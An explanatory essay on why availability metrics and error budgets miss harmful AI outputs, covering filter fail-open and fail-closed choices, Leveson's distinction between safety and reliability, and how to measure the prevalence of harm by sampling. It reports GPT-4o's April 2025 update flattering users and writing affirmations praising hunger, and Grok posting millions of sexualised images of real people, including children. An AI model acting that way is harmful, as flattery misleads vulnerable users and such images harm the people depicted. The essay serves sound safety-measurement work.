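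Filters for broader subjects may do worse. *Azure AI Foundry Agent* (JDA, 2026), a February post on Microsoft's support forum, reported that a forensic engineering firm could not search its own records of forklift accidents. Microsoft's violence filter was blocking the kind of factual descriptions found in court records and insurance claims.

A filter that adds 1% to computation is much easier to leave on than one that adds 24%, so Anthropic's figures weaken the argument that thorough checking is too expensive. They do not settle whether it is too slow, because Anthropic reports computation rather than the delay users experience. A probe may also be more dependable, because it uses the model's own calculations and so should rarely be down while the model is up. The stronger check behind it could still fail.

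### When to refuse and when to let requests through

Failing closed can hurt people too. A blind man may use an app to read the label on a medicine bottle, and a nurse may use one to translate for a patient. If the filter breaks and the service refuses everyone, both lose something they depend on, though neither is asking for anything dangerous. In the example above, failing closed would stop about 100 harmful answers but also refuse nearly a million harmless requests.

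A rough comparison is possible:

failing closed does less damage if p × H > C

Here p is the share of requests that the filter would have correctly stopped, H is the average damage from one of those getting through, and C is the average damage from refusing a request. If p is one in 10,000, a harmful answer has to be more than 10,000 times as bad as a refusal to justify refusing unfiltered requests. Insults and crude jokes do not meet that threshold, but instructions that help someone build a biological weapon plausibly do, even if such requests are far rarer than one in 10,000 and the threshold is therefore higher. The formula is only as accurate as its estimates, and for most kinds of harm nobody knows H to within a factor of ten.

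For some harms, sending an unchecked answer and returning an error message are both poor defaults. Either could hurt a teenager who writes to a chatbot about suicide in the middle of the night. The service could instead show a fixed message with a crisis line, which requires neither the model nor the filter.

The best argument for Microsoft's rule is that it leaves the decision to the developer, who knows more about the users. A children's tutoring app can look for the error object and withhold the answer, while a tool for brainstorming product names can show it. If Azure refused the request instead, no developer could choose to show the answer. But this works only for developers who write the extra check. If the tutoring app's developer checks only the status code, the app will show children unchecked answers even though the developer never decided to allow that.

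A provider could also choose the default by type of harm, failing closed for weapons and open for swearing. But the filter is what sorts requests into types, so while it is down the provider would have to rely on things it knows without reading the request, such as whether the app is for children or whether the agent can spend money. Work that isn't urgent, such as an overnight batch job, can wait until the filter is back.

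A filter with two stages allows another compromise. Suppose the larger classifier in the third design goes down for 43.2 minutes while the small one keeps running. The service could answer the 90% of requests that the small classifier labels harmless and refuse the rest. It would then refuse about 100,000 requests instead of a million, and use a tenth of the error budget instead of all of it.

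## Why a harmful answer counts as a successful request

Even a filter that never breaks down will miss some harmful answers. The usual reliability metrics count those answers as successes, for reasons that fit into a short argument:

1. An indicator sorts requests into good and bad by signals that the system itself produces, such as status codes and response times.
2. Harm depends on what an answer contains, who receives it and what happens afterwards. Status codes and response times carry no information about any of these.
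3. A request that does not count as bad uses none of the error budget and alerts nobody.
4. Therefore a service can do harm without any change in its reliability metrics.

Griffith and Furino's Bloomberg slides include an objective for a language model service. The user wants "a successful response from this LLM Inference service for each request", and the target is a success rate above 99.9%. They count a call as successful if it returns any code outside the 5XX range. Under this definition, an answer that puts a kidney patient in hospital counts as a success, and so does a set of fraudulent emails in a bank's name.

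Google calls the outcome that matters to users the indicator's specification, and the way of measuring it the implementation. The word "successful" in the Bloomberg specification could cover the quality of the answer, but the implementation covers only the status code. For many services, the status code is a reasonable proxy. If a bank's server returns a customer's balance with code 200, the balance is nearly always right, because the server only had to look it up. A language model, however, generates each answer and can produce a dangerous one without any technical fault.

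Griffith and Furino know that content matters. They list the correctness of a model's output among the main problems with language models, and they suggest having one model judge another's work. But none of this enters the 99.9% objective. (Their dashboards are demonstrations, so they are not evidence of how Bloomberg measures its live systems.)

### A hundred thousand harmful answers

For the service with a billion requests in 30 days, an objective of 99.9% permits a million failures. Suppose 400,000 requests fail for technical reasons and another 100,000 receive answers that seriously harm someone. Availability is 99.96%, because only the technical failures count against it. It would be the same if safety staff prevented all the harmful answers, or if the harmful answers increased tenfold.

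The obvious remedy is to relabel harmful answers as errors, but this changes very little:

| | Harmful answers count as successes | Harmful answers count as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Bad events | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| Availability | 99.96% | 99.95% |
| Error budget used | 40% | 50% |
| Average burn rate | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Releases stop | No | No |

The 100,000 harmful answers use 10% of the error budget, as much as a complete outage of 4.3 minutes. If the service gives them at a steady pace, that is about 139 an hour and a burn rate of 0.1, far too low to trigger any of Google's suggested alerts. The team would still have half its budget left for new releases.

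Relabelling does help when the harm comes suddenly. If a bad release caused all 100,000 harmful answers in one hour, they would make up 7.2% of that hour's requests. The burn rate would be 72, and an engineer would get an alert within minutes. A weakness present in the model since launch would not cause such a jump.

The remedy fails because an error budget gives every bad event the same weight, even a timeout, which usually just makes someone wait a few seconds and try again. Google suggests separate objectives for requests of different importance, for example 99.99% availability for premium customers and 99.9% for free ones. A team can sort requests that way because it knows in advance who is paying, but it learns how harmful an answer was only afterwards, if at all. Severity tiers would therefore need someone or something to grade the answers.

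### Blocked requests that count as failures

The same rule can make a working safeguard look like a fault. If a gateway blocks a request for help with a bomb and returns a 5XX code, measured availability falls even though the system worked as intended. Azure avoids this by returning code 400 for a blocked prompt. But if a business that builds an app on Azure counts every code except 200 as a failure, a correct block still lowers the app's measured availability.

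If every request flagged by Anthropic's newest classifiers counted as a server error, the filter alone would use half the error budget under a 99.9% reliability target. The 2025 version of the classifiers would use nearly four times the whole budget, and the team would have to stop releases until someone changed the status code or loosened the filter.

### Reliability and safety as separate properties

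Engineers in other industries had to distinguish reliability from safety long before language models existed. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents, gives the standard account in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that dependably produces its chemicals but releases toxic material into the surrounding area is reliable but unsafe.

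An accident can also happen when every part of a system works. Leveson's example is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed on Mars. Its landing legs produced stray signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal. The software treated the signals as a sign of landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. Neither the legs nor the software failed, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact.

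A system can also be unreliable but safe if it fails often but always into a harmless state. Leveson applies the same idea to people, since an operator who ignores the written procedure is unreliable but sometimes prevents an accident by doing so. A chatbot for choosing holiday reading could fail closed every time its filter broke and miss its availability objective every month without hurting anyone.

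Leveson separates requirements from constraints. A chemical plant's requirement is to make chemicals, and one of its constraints is that it must not poison the neighbours. For an AI service, a fast answer without a server error is a requirement, and not helping a fraudster is a constraint. The two can conflict. Leveson describes having to choose between retreating to a safe state and continuing to operate at a higher risk. This is the choice between failing closed and failing open.

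These definitions allow a reliability metric to count harm. Reliability is relative to a set of requirements, so a company could write "gives no help with weapons" into the specification, and an answer that gave such help would then be a failure. Leveson also says that safety is part of the purpose of some systems, such as healthcare and air traffic control, and a crisis-support chatbot is arguably another. But a metric built on the usual requirements will leave out any harm those requirements don't cover.

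Site reliability engineers have read Leveson, who spoke at one of their conferences in 2019, and Google has since applied her method to its own systems. But her distinction between safety and reliability is easily lost. Nolan (2020), in *Constraints and Controls*, a column for systems engineers, recommends Leveson's approach and then writes of "Safety (or reliability, from our perspective)". Nolan's examples of hazards include an error rate above 0.1% and the loss of user data. Treating the two words as equivalent did little damage for the website outages Nolan had in mind, but it removes the distinction Leveson was drawing when a service's answers can hurt people.

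### Whether an indicator could include correctness

Most availability indicators use status codes, but the definition of an indicator does not require this. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* counts a response with code 200 and the wrong content as an "implicit" error, and warns that only end-to-end tests of the system can detect such errors.

Google's workbook describes two ways to measure correctness. Engineers can run test data with known right outputs and count the matches. Or they can sample real inputs and outputs and determine the right outputs separately, which is likely to cost more. For a language model, the first method would be a fixed set of questions with known answers, and the second might be a doctor checking a sample of medical answers. Both methods are possible, so reliability metrics miss harm at least partly because of how people choose to define a successful request.

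Even a careful check of the answer will miss some harms, though. The man with kidney disease and a healthy user might receive the same advice about salt substitutes, and a doctor who saw only the question and the answer would mark both answers correct. Other harms are visible in the output itself, such as a sexualised image of a child, which is harmful whoever asked for it.

Engineers also have a practical reason to prefer simple signals. Google wants every rule that wakes someone to represent a clear failure, and says never to send an alert just because "something seems a bit weird". A 5XX code meets that standard, but a classifier's estimate that an answer has a 60% chance of encouraging self-harm does not. Engineers woken every night by such estimates would start to ignore alerts, including the real ones.

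An incident at Anthropic in 2025 shows how long a fault in an AI service's answers can last. *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a bug lowered the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater effect from 29 August. A second bug affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 between 26 August and 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3. If 1% of requests had returned server errors instead, the error budget for a 99.9% reliability target would have run out in three days. Anthropic did not open an incident until early September, about a month after the first bug appeared, and it thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find both bugs.

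Anthropic fixed the bugs and published a technical postmortem on 17 September. The bugs had lowered the quality of the models' answers, but Anthropic reported no harm from them. The company still recorded them on its status page, alongside its outages, as an incident affecting its API, chat service and coding tool. A provider can therefore treat bad answers as an incident even when its servers are working.

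### Whether users would complain

Google treats user happiness, not the status code, as the real goal, and recommends comparing the error budget with complaints. In one of its charts, users filed 40 support tickets on a day when the service used none of its error budget. Google says that if there are many such days, the objective "lacks coverage" and the team should change it. This check would also find harmful answers if the people who received them complained.

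An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows why reliability metrics might not register harm. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the update, describes how ChatGPT wrote affirmations in praise of hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

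OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, with mostly good results. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, adds details that OpenAI left out.

| Test before release | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
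| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| A/B test, which gave the new version to a small group of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers thought it slightly off |
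| Sycophancy evaluation | Whether the model flatters or agrees too readily | Not yet part of the launch process |

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Those users honestly reported what they enjoyed. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which probably made the model more agreeable. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People rate an answer when they read it, but the damage from constant agreement can take weeks to appear.

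Adding a satisfaction score would have made matters worse. When a service meets its objective, needs little manual work and has happy customers, Google suggests that the team release changes faster or move engineers to other services. If OpenAI's servers were running well during the A/B test, the flattering model would have met all three conditions.

Users complained once everyone had the update. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable, so some people may have had the flattering model for longer. Putting stability first was sensible if the new system prompt had already removed much of the problem, as OpenAI believed.

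Complaints were less effective against milder flattery. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update lasted only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases, and a crisis during a conversation does not prove that the chatbot caused it. But someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed the secrets of the universe is unlikely to report a problem. One of the first warnings Altman received, in March, was a series of emails from people who were thrilled with their conversations.

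### Whether harm costs the company later

Managers track users and revenue even if their reliability metrics omit harm. Harm may eventually show up in the accounts through lost customers, lawsuits or fines. In Grok's case, the financial and legal risks came later than the harm, and business at first appeared to be very good.

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which owns the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's public account to undress people in real photographs, including children, and Grok posted the results. Requests increased sharply on 31 December, after Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counts more than 4.4 million Grok images from then until 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

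Several outside groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to examine a random sample, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the Center's detailed figures. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026) gives an earlier estimate, made for the research group AI Forensics. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a one-day count by Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes.

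| Estimate by | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
| Bouchaud | About 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
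| Oh | 24 hours of posts in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 an hour |

The percentages differ mainly because the definitions differ. The Center's definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so it would cover the picture of himself that Musk was happy to share. None of the totals is a count of people harmed. Still, 1.8 million images in nine days is about 8,300 an hour, which is close to Oh's figure.

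The estimates for children are less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. In Bouchaud's sample, 2% of all images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, which is a broader category. Google's Gemini model judged the ages, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

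Grok completed the request behind every image it posted, so an ordinary availability indicator would count all of those requests as successful. A reliability team would probably have noticed the fourteenfold increase in images, because traffic is one of the four signals that Google recommends watching. But the usual response to more traffic is to add capacity. A satisfaction survey of the people making the requests would also have missed most of the harm, which fell on the women and children in the photographs.

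X's commercial figures looked good too. On 6 January, its head of product announced that engagement over the previous days had been the highest in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and nobody has shown how much of the increase they caused. At OpenAI, the safer model that replaced GPT-4o caused commercial worries. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

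Governments and regulators did eventually respond. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, Ofcom can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that India ordered a review of Grok and that Indonesia blocked access to it. Even a nationwide block need not lower availability measured at the server, because the blocked requests never reach it.

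X responded on 8 January by limiting image generation by Grok's public account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. By 15 January it had said the account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom welcomed this but kept its investigation open. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that Grok's own app and website still let people generate sexual images in private.

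Harm can cost a company money, and that prospect probably influenced X's decisions. But X took eight days after Musk's post to impose its first limit, and by then Grok had posted millions of images. By comparison, a burn-rate alert for a severe outage reaches an engineer within minutes.

### Whether another team is watching

This argument applies only to the reliability metrics. The company as a whole may still notice harm, because a large AI company normally has other staff looking for it. OpenAI had two such teams in the spring of 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Its investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, noticed the flattery before the April release and set up a discussion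 channel about it, but its warning did not stop the release.

A test for sycophancy would have made that warning harder to dismiss. Anthropic had already developed one in 2022. OpenAI was working on its own when it released the update, and sped up the work afterwards.

OpenAI also changed its release rules, promising to test models for sycophancy before launch and to treat problems such as deception and hallucination as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even minor updates. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, compared the company's account of this "personality bug" to a good outage postmortem.

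By November 2025, OpenAI was also searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, which can detect harm that appears only after a launch. Its new release rules gave testers' warnings more weight but did not set a rate of harmful answers that would require the company to withdraw a model.

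## How the rate of harm can be measured in production

A company can withdraw a model for exceeding a set rate of harm only if someone measures that rate while people are using the model. The method resembles an opinion poll. Reviewers judge a sample of real traffic, and the company uses the results to estimate the rate in the rest. YouTube and Facebook have published such estimates for years, and OpenAI has published a few for ChatGPT.

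### Choosing what to count

A harm indicator is the share of events that are harmful, so someone has to decide what one event is. It could be an answer, a conversation, a user or an account. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations with a chatbot in a month, and each conversation contains ten answers. Ten of the 100,000 answers are harmful. The rate depends on the unit and on who received them:

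| Unit | Ten users receive one harmful answer each | One user receives all ten in a single conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Conversation | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| User | 1% | 0.1% |

Answers are the easiest unit to sample, but the rate of harm per answer is the same in both cases. The rate per user distinguishes them, but the company then has to link everything that one person did. Accounts don't correspond exactly to users, because a fraudster may hold fifty accounts and a hospital's entire staff may share one.

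*SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) measures harm per conversation. A language model played users with different personalities in 6,300 test conversations with seven models, and a conversation counted as defective if it contained at least one harmful turn. Harm increased with the length of the conversation. Some increase is inevitable with this measure, because longer conversations contain more answers that could be harmful. If every answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 4.9% of five-answer conversations contain a harmful one, and 6.8% of seven-answer conversations do. A provider's rate of defective conversations would therefore rise if its users started having longer conversations, even if its answers were no worse.

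Harm has to be defined precisely enough for two reviewers to reach the same verdict on the same answer. Reviewers are much less likely to disagree about "recommends more than the maximum dose on the drug's label" than about "dangerous medical advice", but the narrower definition misses other harmful advice, such as telling a kidney patient to try a salt substitute.

Every item must have a known chance of being sampled, including items that no detector flagged, and reviewers need time to judge the sample. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. Measuring the rate of harm is less demanding, because reviewing a sample of 10,000 answers takes the same work whether the service handles a million requests or a billion. However, measurement does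 not help people whose conversations fall outside the sample.

### Prevalence and counts of detected violations

Many safety statistics count what a company caught, such as prompts blocked, posts removed or accounts banned. These counts fall when there is less harm, but they also fall when detection gets worse. Suppose a model would give 100,000 harmful answers in a month, and a filter stops 80% of them. Then a faulty update reduces that to 40%:

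| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers the model writes | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful answers the filter blocks | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Harmful answers that reach users | 20,000 | 60,000 |

Three times as many harmful answers are reaching users, but a manager who saw only the number of blocked answers would think that the problem had halved. Prevalence, measured on a random sample of delivered answers, would show the increase.

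Facebook gave the same reason for preferring prevalence to its "proactive rate", the share of removed hate speech that its own systems found before any user reported it. That rate had passed 97%, but Facebook (2021) acknowledged that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". A company that removes 100 posts and finds 97 of them itself has a proactive rate of 97%, whether it missed ten other posts or ten thousand.

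User reports have a similar weakness. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between the prevalence of forbidden content on Pinterest, an image-sharing site, and confirmed user reports. Some people do not report such content because they were looking for it.

Social media companies measure harmful content by counting views rather than posts. Facebook (2018) reasoned that hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than hate speech seen ten times in half an hour. Facebook (2019) compared the method to testing air for pollution, where a monitoring station measures the concentration of a pollutant in a sample of air, whatever its source. A sample of views includes content that the company never detected, found too late, or reviewed and wrongly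 left up.

For a chatbot, counting views usually gives the same result as counting answers, because one person reads each answer. The two counts differ when many people see the same output. For example, Grok posted its images on a public social network, and an AI agent can send one fraudulent email to 5,000 people.

### Figures from YouTube and Meta

YouTube estimates the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, which it calls the violative view rate. Google takes a sample of views, and reviewers decide whether each sampled video breaks the rules. YouTube started tracking the rate in 2017, and by 2021 it was the company's main measure of its work against harmful content, according to YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*. The first figure it published, for the last quarter of 2020, was 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in every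 10,000. Google's *Transparency Report* gives 0.63% to 0.72% for the last quarter of 2017 and 0.08% to 0.09% for the last quarter of 2024. Most of the decline came before 2020.

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals that reflect only sampling error. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* says that the ranges do not account for the quality of the reviewers' decisions. The rate excludes spam and livestreams.

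A change in the rules also changes the rate. When YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, the rate rose slightly, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, though viewers may have been watching the same videos as before.

Meta publishes a separate prevalence for each type of violation. For the third quarter of 2022, Meta's *Q3 One Pager* (2022) put bullying and harassment at 0.08% of views on Facebook and 0.04% to 0.05% on Instagram. For the second quarter of 2026, the latest available, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook, and violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21%.

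The figure for violent content has tripled since the end of 2024, when it was 0.06% to 0.07%, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta attributed the first part of the rise to more sharing of such content and to its efforts to remove fewer posts by mistake, and the increase in the first half of 2026 to "real world events".

Some of the changes in Meta's figures come from changes in how it measures. In 2024, the measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook rose because reviewers learned to label violations more accurately, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a similar explanation for an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, in the last quarter of 2025. In the same document, Meta announced in March 2026 that it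 would use AI tools to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 may therefore have been measured differently from earlier ones, and the published summary does not include an estimate of the effect.

If a company relaxes its rules, the prevalence of violations it measures can fall even though people see the same content. Outsiders can avoid this problem by keeping their own definition fixed. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate examined nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress, from the six months before and after Meta eased its moderation. The Center found a steep rise in violent threats, using a definition that did not depend on Meta's policy. Politics also changed between the two periods, so the comparison cannot show that the new rules caused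 all of the rise.

A company could also reduce prevalence by deleting anything remotely suspicious, but this would lower the share of its enforcement actions that were correct. Meta now publishes this share, which it defines in *Precision* (2025). It was about 91% on Facebook in mid-2026, so roughly nine in every 100 actions affected content that broke no rule. An AI provider would need a similar figure for harmless requests that it refused.

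Few other companies publish prevalence. In 2023, *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) could find only Facebook, YouTube and Snap.

### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for both users and messages:

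| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures differ in definition as well as in unit. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI said all of these figures were initial estimates and might change materially as its methods improved.

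OpenAI has since reported more users but no new rates. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, gives more than 900 million users a week. If the October rates still applied, about 1.35 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Yearly totals are much harder to estimate. The share of users showing signs of suicidal planning or intent over a year could range from 0.15%, if the same people showed them every week, to 7.8%, if different people did each week.

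These are rates of distress among users, and most of those people were presumably unwell for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. Calculating a rate of harm would also require knowing how often the model answered them badly. OpenAI published only relative changes for live traffic. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm by 65%. The share of answers that were unsatisfactory could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

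OpenAI's test results do not measure the rate of harm in production. The updated model behaved as desired in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI chose those conversations because models were likely to fail in them. It states that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026. The news article *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) is mainly about a failure of detection. A count of alerts sent leaves out the alerts that should have been sent but weren't, so a company that tracked only that count could mistake such a failure for an improvement in teenagers' mental health.

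### How many answers to review

Serious harm is rare, so even a large random sample gives an imprecise estimate of its rate. If 0.1% of answers are harmful, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random will find about ten. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. For a service with a billion requests a month, that is about 480,000 to 1.8 million harmful answers a month.

| Answers reviewed | Harmful answers found, if the true rate is 0.1% | 95% confidence interval |
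|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.094% to 0.106% |

To make the interval ten times narrower, the company has to review about a hundred times as many answers. Reviewers could easily miss a major improvement with a sample of 10,000. If a new safeguard halved the rate to 0.05%, they would expect to find five harmful answers instead of ten, and chance alone often produces a difference that large.

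These intervals assume that the answers are independent of one another, and answers from the same conversation are not. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of answers taken from each conversation, and r is the correlation between them. With 20 answers per conversation and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so 10,000 answers contain about as much information as 950 independent ones. A company that wants an answer rate should therefore take one answer from each of many conversations, although the reviewer may have to read the rest of the conversation to understand the answer.

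### Counting with a classifier

A classifier can examine every answer, which removes the problem of small samples. But it makes mistakes, and when harm is rare, most of its flags are wrong. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it leaves alone. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and examines a million answers, of which 1,000 are harmful:

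| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 1.09% of the traffic, about eleven times the true rate of harm, and only 8% of its flags are correct. OpenAI describes the same difficulty with its own estimates and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

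If the classifier's error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their effect. Let p be the true rate, q the share of answers that the classifier flags, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The flags consist of harmful answers that it caught and harmless ones that it got wrong:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

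p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 ÷ 0.89 = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is exactly the true rate.

But the formula gives the correct rate only because the example uses the exact specificity. Suppose the company believes that the specificity is 99% and is wrong by a tenth of a percentage point. If the true specificity is 99.1%, the classifier flags 0.989% of the traffic, and the formula gives (0.00989 − 0.01) ÷ 0.89, or about −0.012%, which is impossible for a rate of harm. If the true specificity is 98.9%, the estimate is 0.21%, twice the real figure.

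Measuring specificity precisely enough requires many checked answers. With 38,000 harmless answers that reviewers have checked, the company would know a specificity of 99% to within about 0.1 percentage points, which is the same size as the error that made the estimate negative. To reduce the margin to 0.01 points, it would need about 3.8 million such answers.

Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for Pinterest, where a language model labels the samples. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. They therefore write the model's instructions mainly to avoid false positives, while limiting the share of violations it misses. They apply the Rogan–Gladen correction only when false positives make up roughly a tenth or more of the measured rate.

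### Sampling where harm is more likely

Classifiers are more useful for choosing what to review. Pinterest's software samples images each day and is more likely to pick those that are widely viewed or that existing safety models rate as risky. It then gives each image less weight the more likely it was to be picked, so oversampling risky images does not inflate the estimate. For the same number of labels, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

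The classifier from the example above can do the same for an AI service. Reviewers could read 5,000 answers that it flagged and 5,000 that it did not, instead of 10,000 chosen at random. They would expect to find about 413 harmful answers in the flagged group and probably none or one in the other. Weighting each group by its share of traffic would then give a margin of error of about 0.03 percentage points instead of 0.06. With the reviewers' verdicts, there is also no need to know the classifier's specificity.

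Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged answers, which make up 99% of the traffic. A company that reviewed only flagged answers would have no estimate of what its classifier missed.

Sampling suspicious items too heavily can make the estimate less precise, because a single harmful item found in the rarely sampled traffic then gets a large weight. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the risk score made the confidence interval 46% narrower, but very heavy use made it 2.9 times as wide as it was with moderate use.

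Pinterest typically labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area and can reliably detect weekly changes of about 5% to 6.5% in the prevalence of harmful content. Larger changes trigger an alert to an on-call employee. Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential, so outsiders can assess its method but not how much harmful content the site has.

### When reviewers find nothing

For the rarest and worst harms, reviewers may find no cases at all. A sample without a single hit still limits how common the harm can be, as with the launch tests described earlier. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding nothing in n independent reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a simple rule:

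upper limit with 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ n

If reviewers found no harm in the 5,000 unflagged answers above, they could conclude only that the rate among unflagged answers is probably below 0.06%, which is six times the true rate of about 0.01%. To show that a harm occurs in fewer than one answer in a million, they would have to check three million answers and find no harm. At one minute each, this would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work for one person. Even then, a service with a billion requests a month could give up to 1,000 harmful answers every month.

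*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate a minimum for the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a single prompt. Ordinary sampling does this poorly when harmful answers are rare. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave four harmful answers at a high randomness setting but none at a lower one, where sampling could therefore show only that the probability was at least zero.

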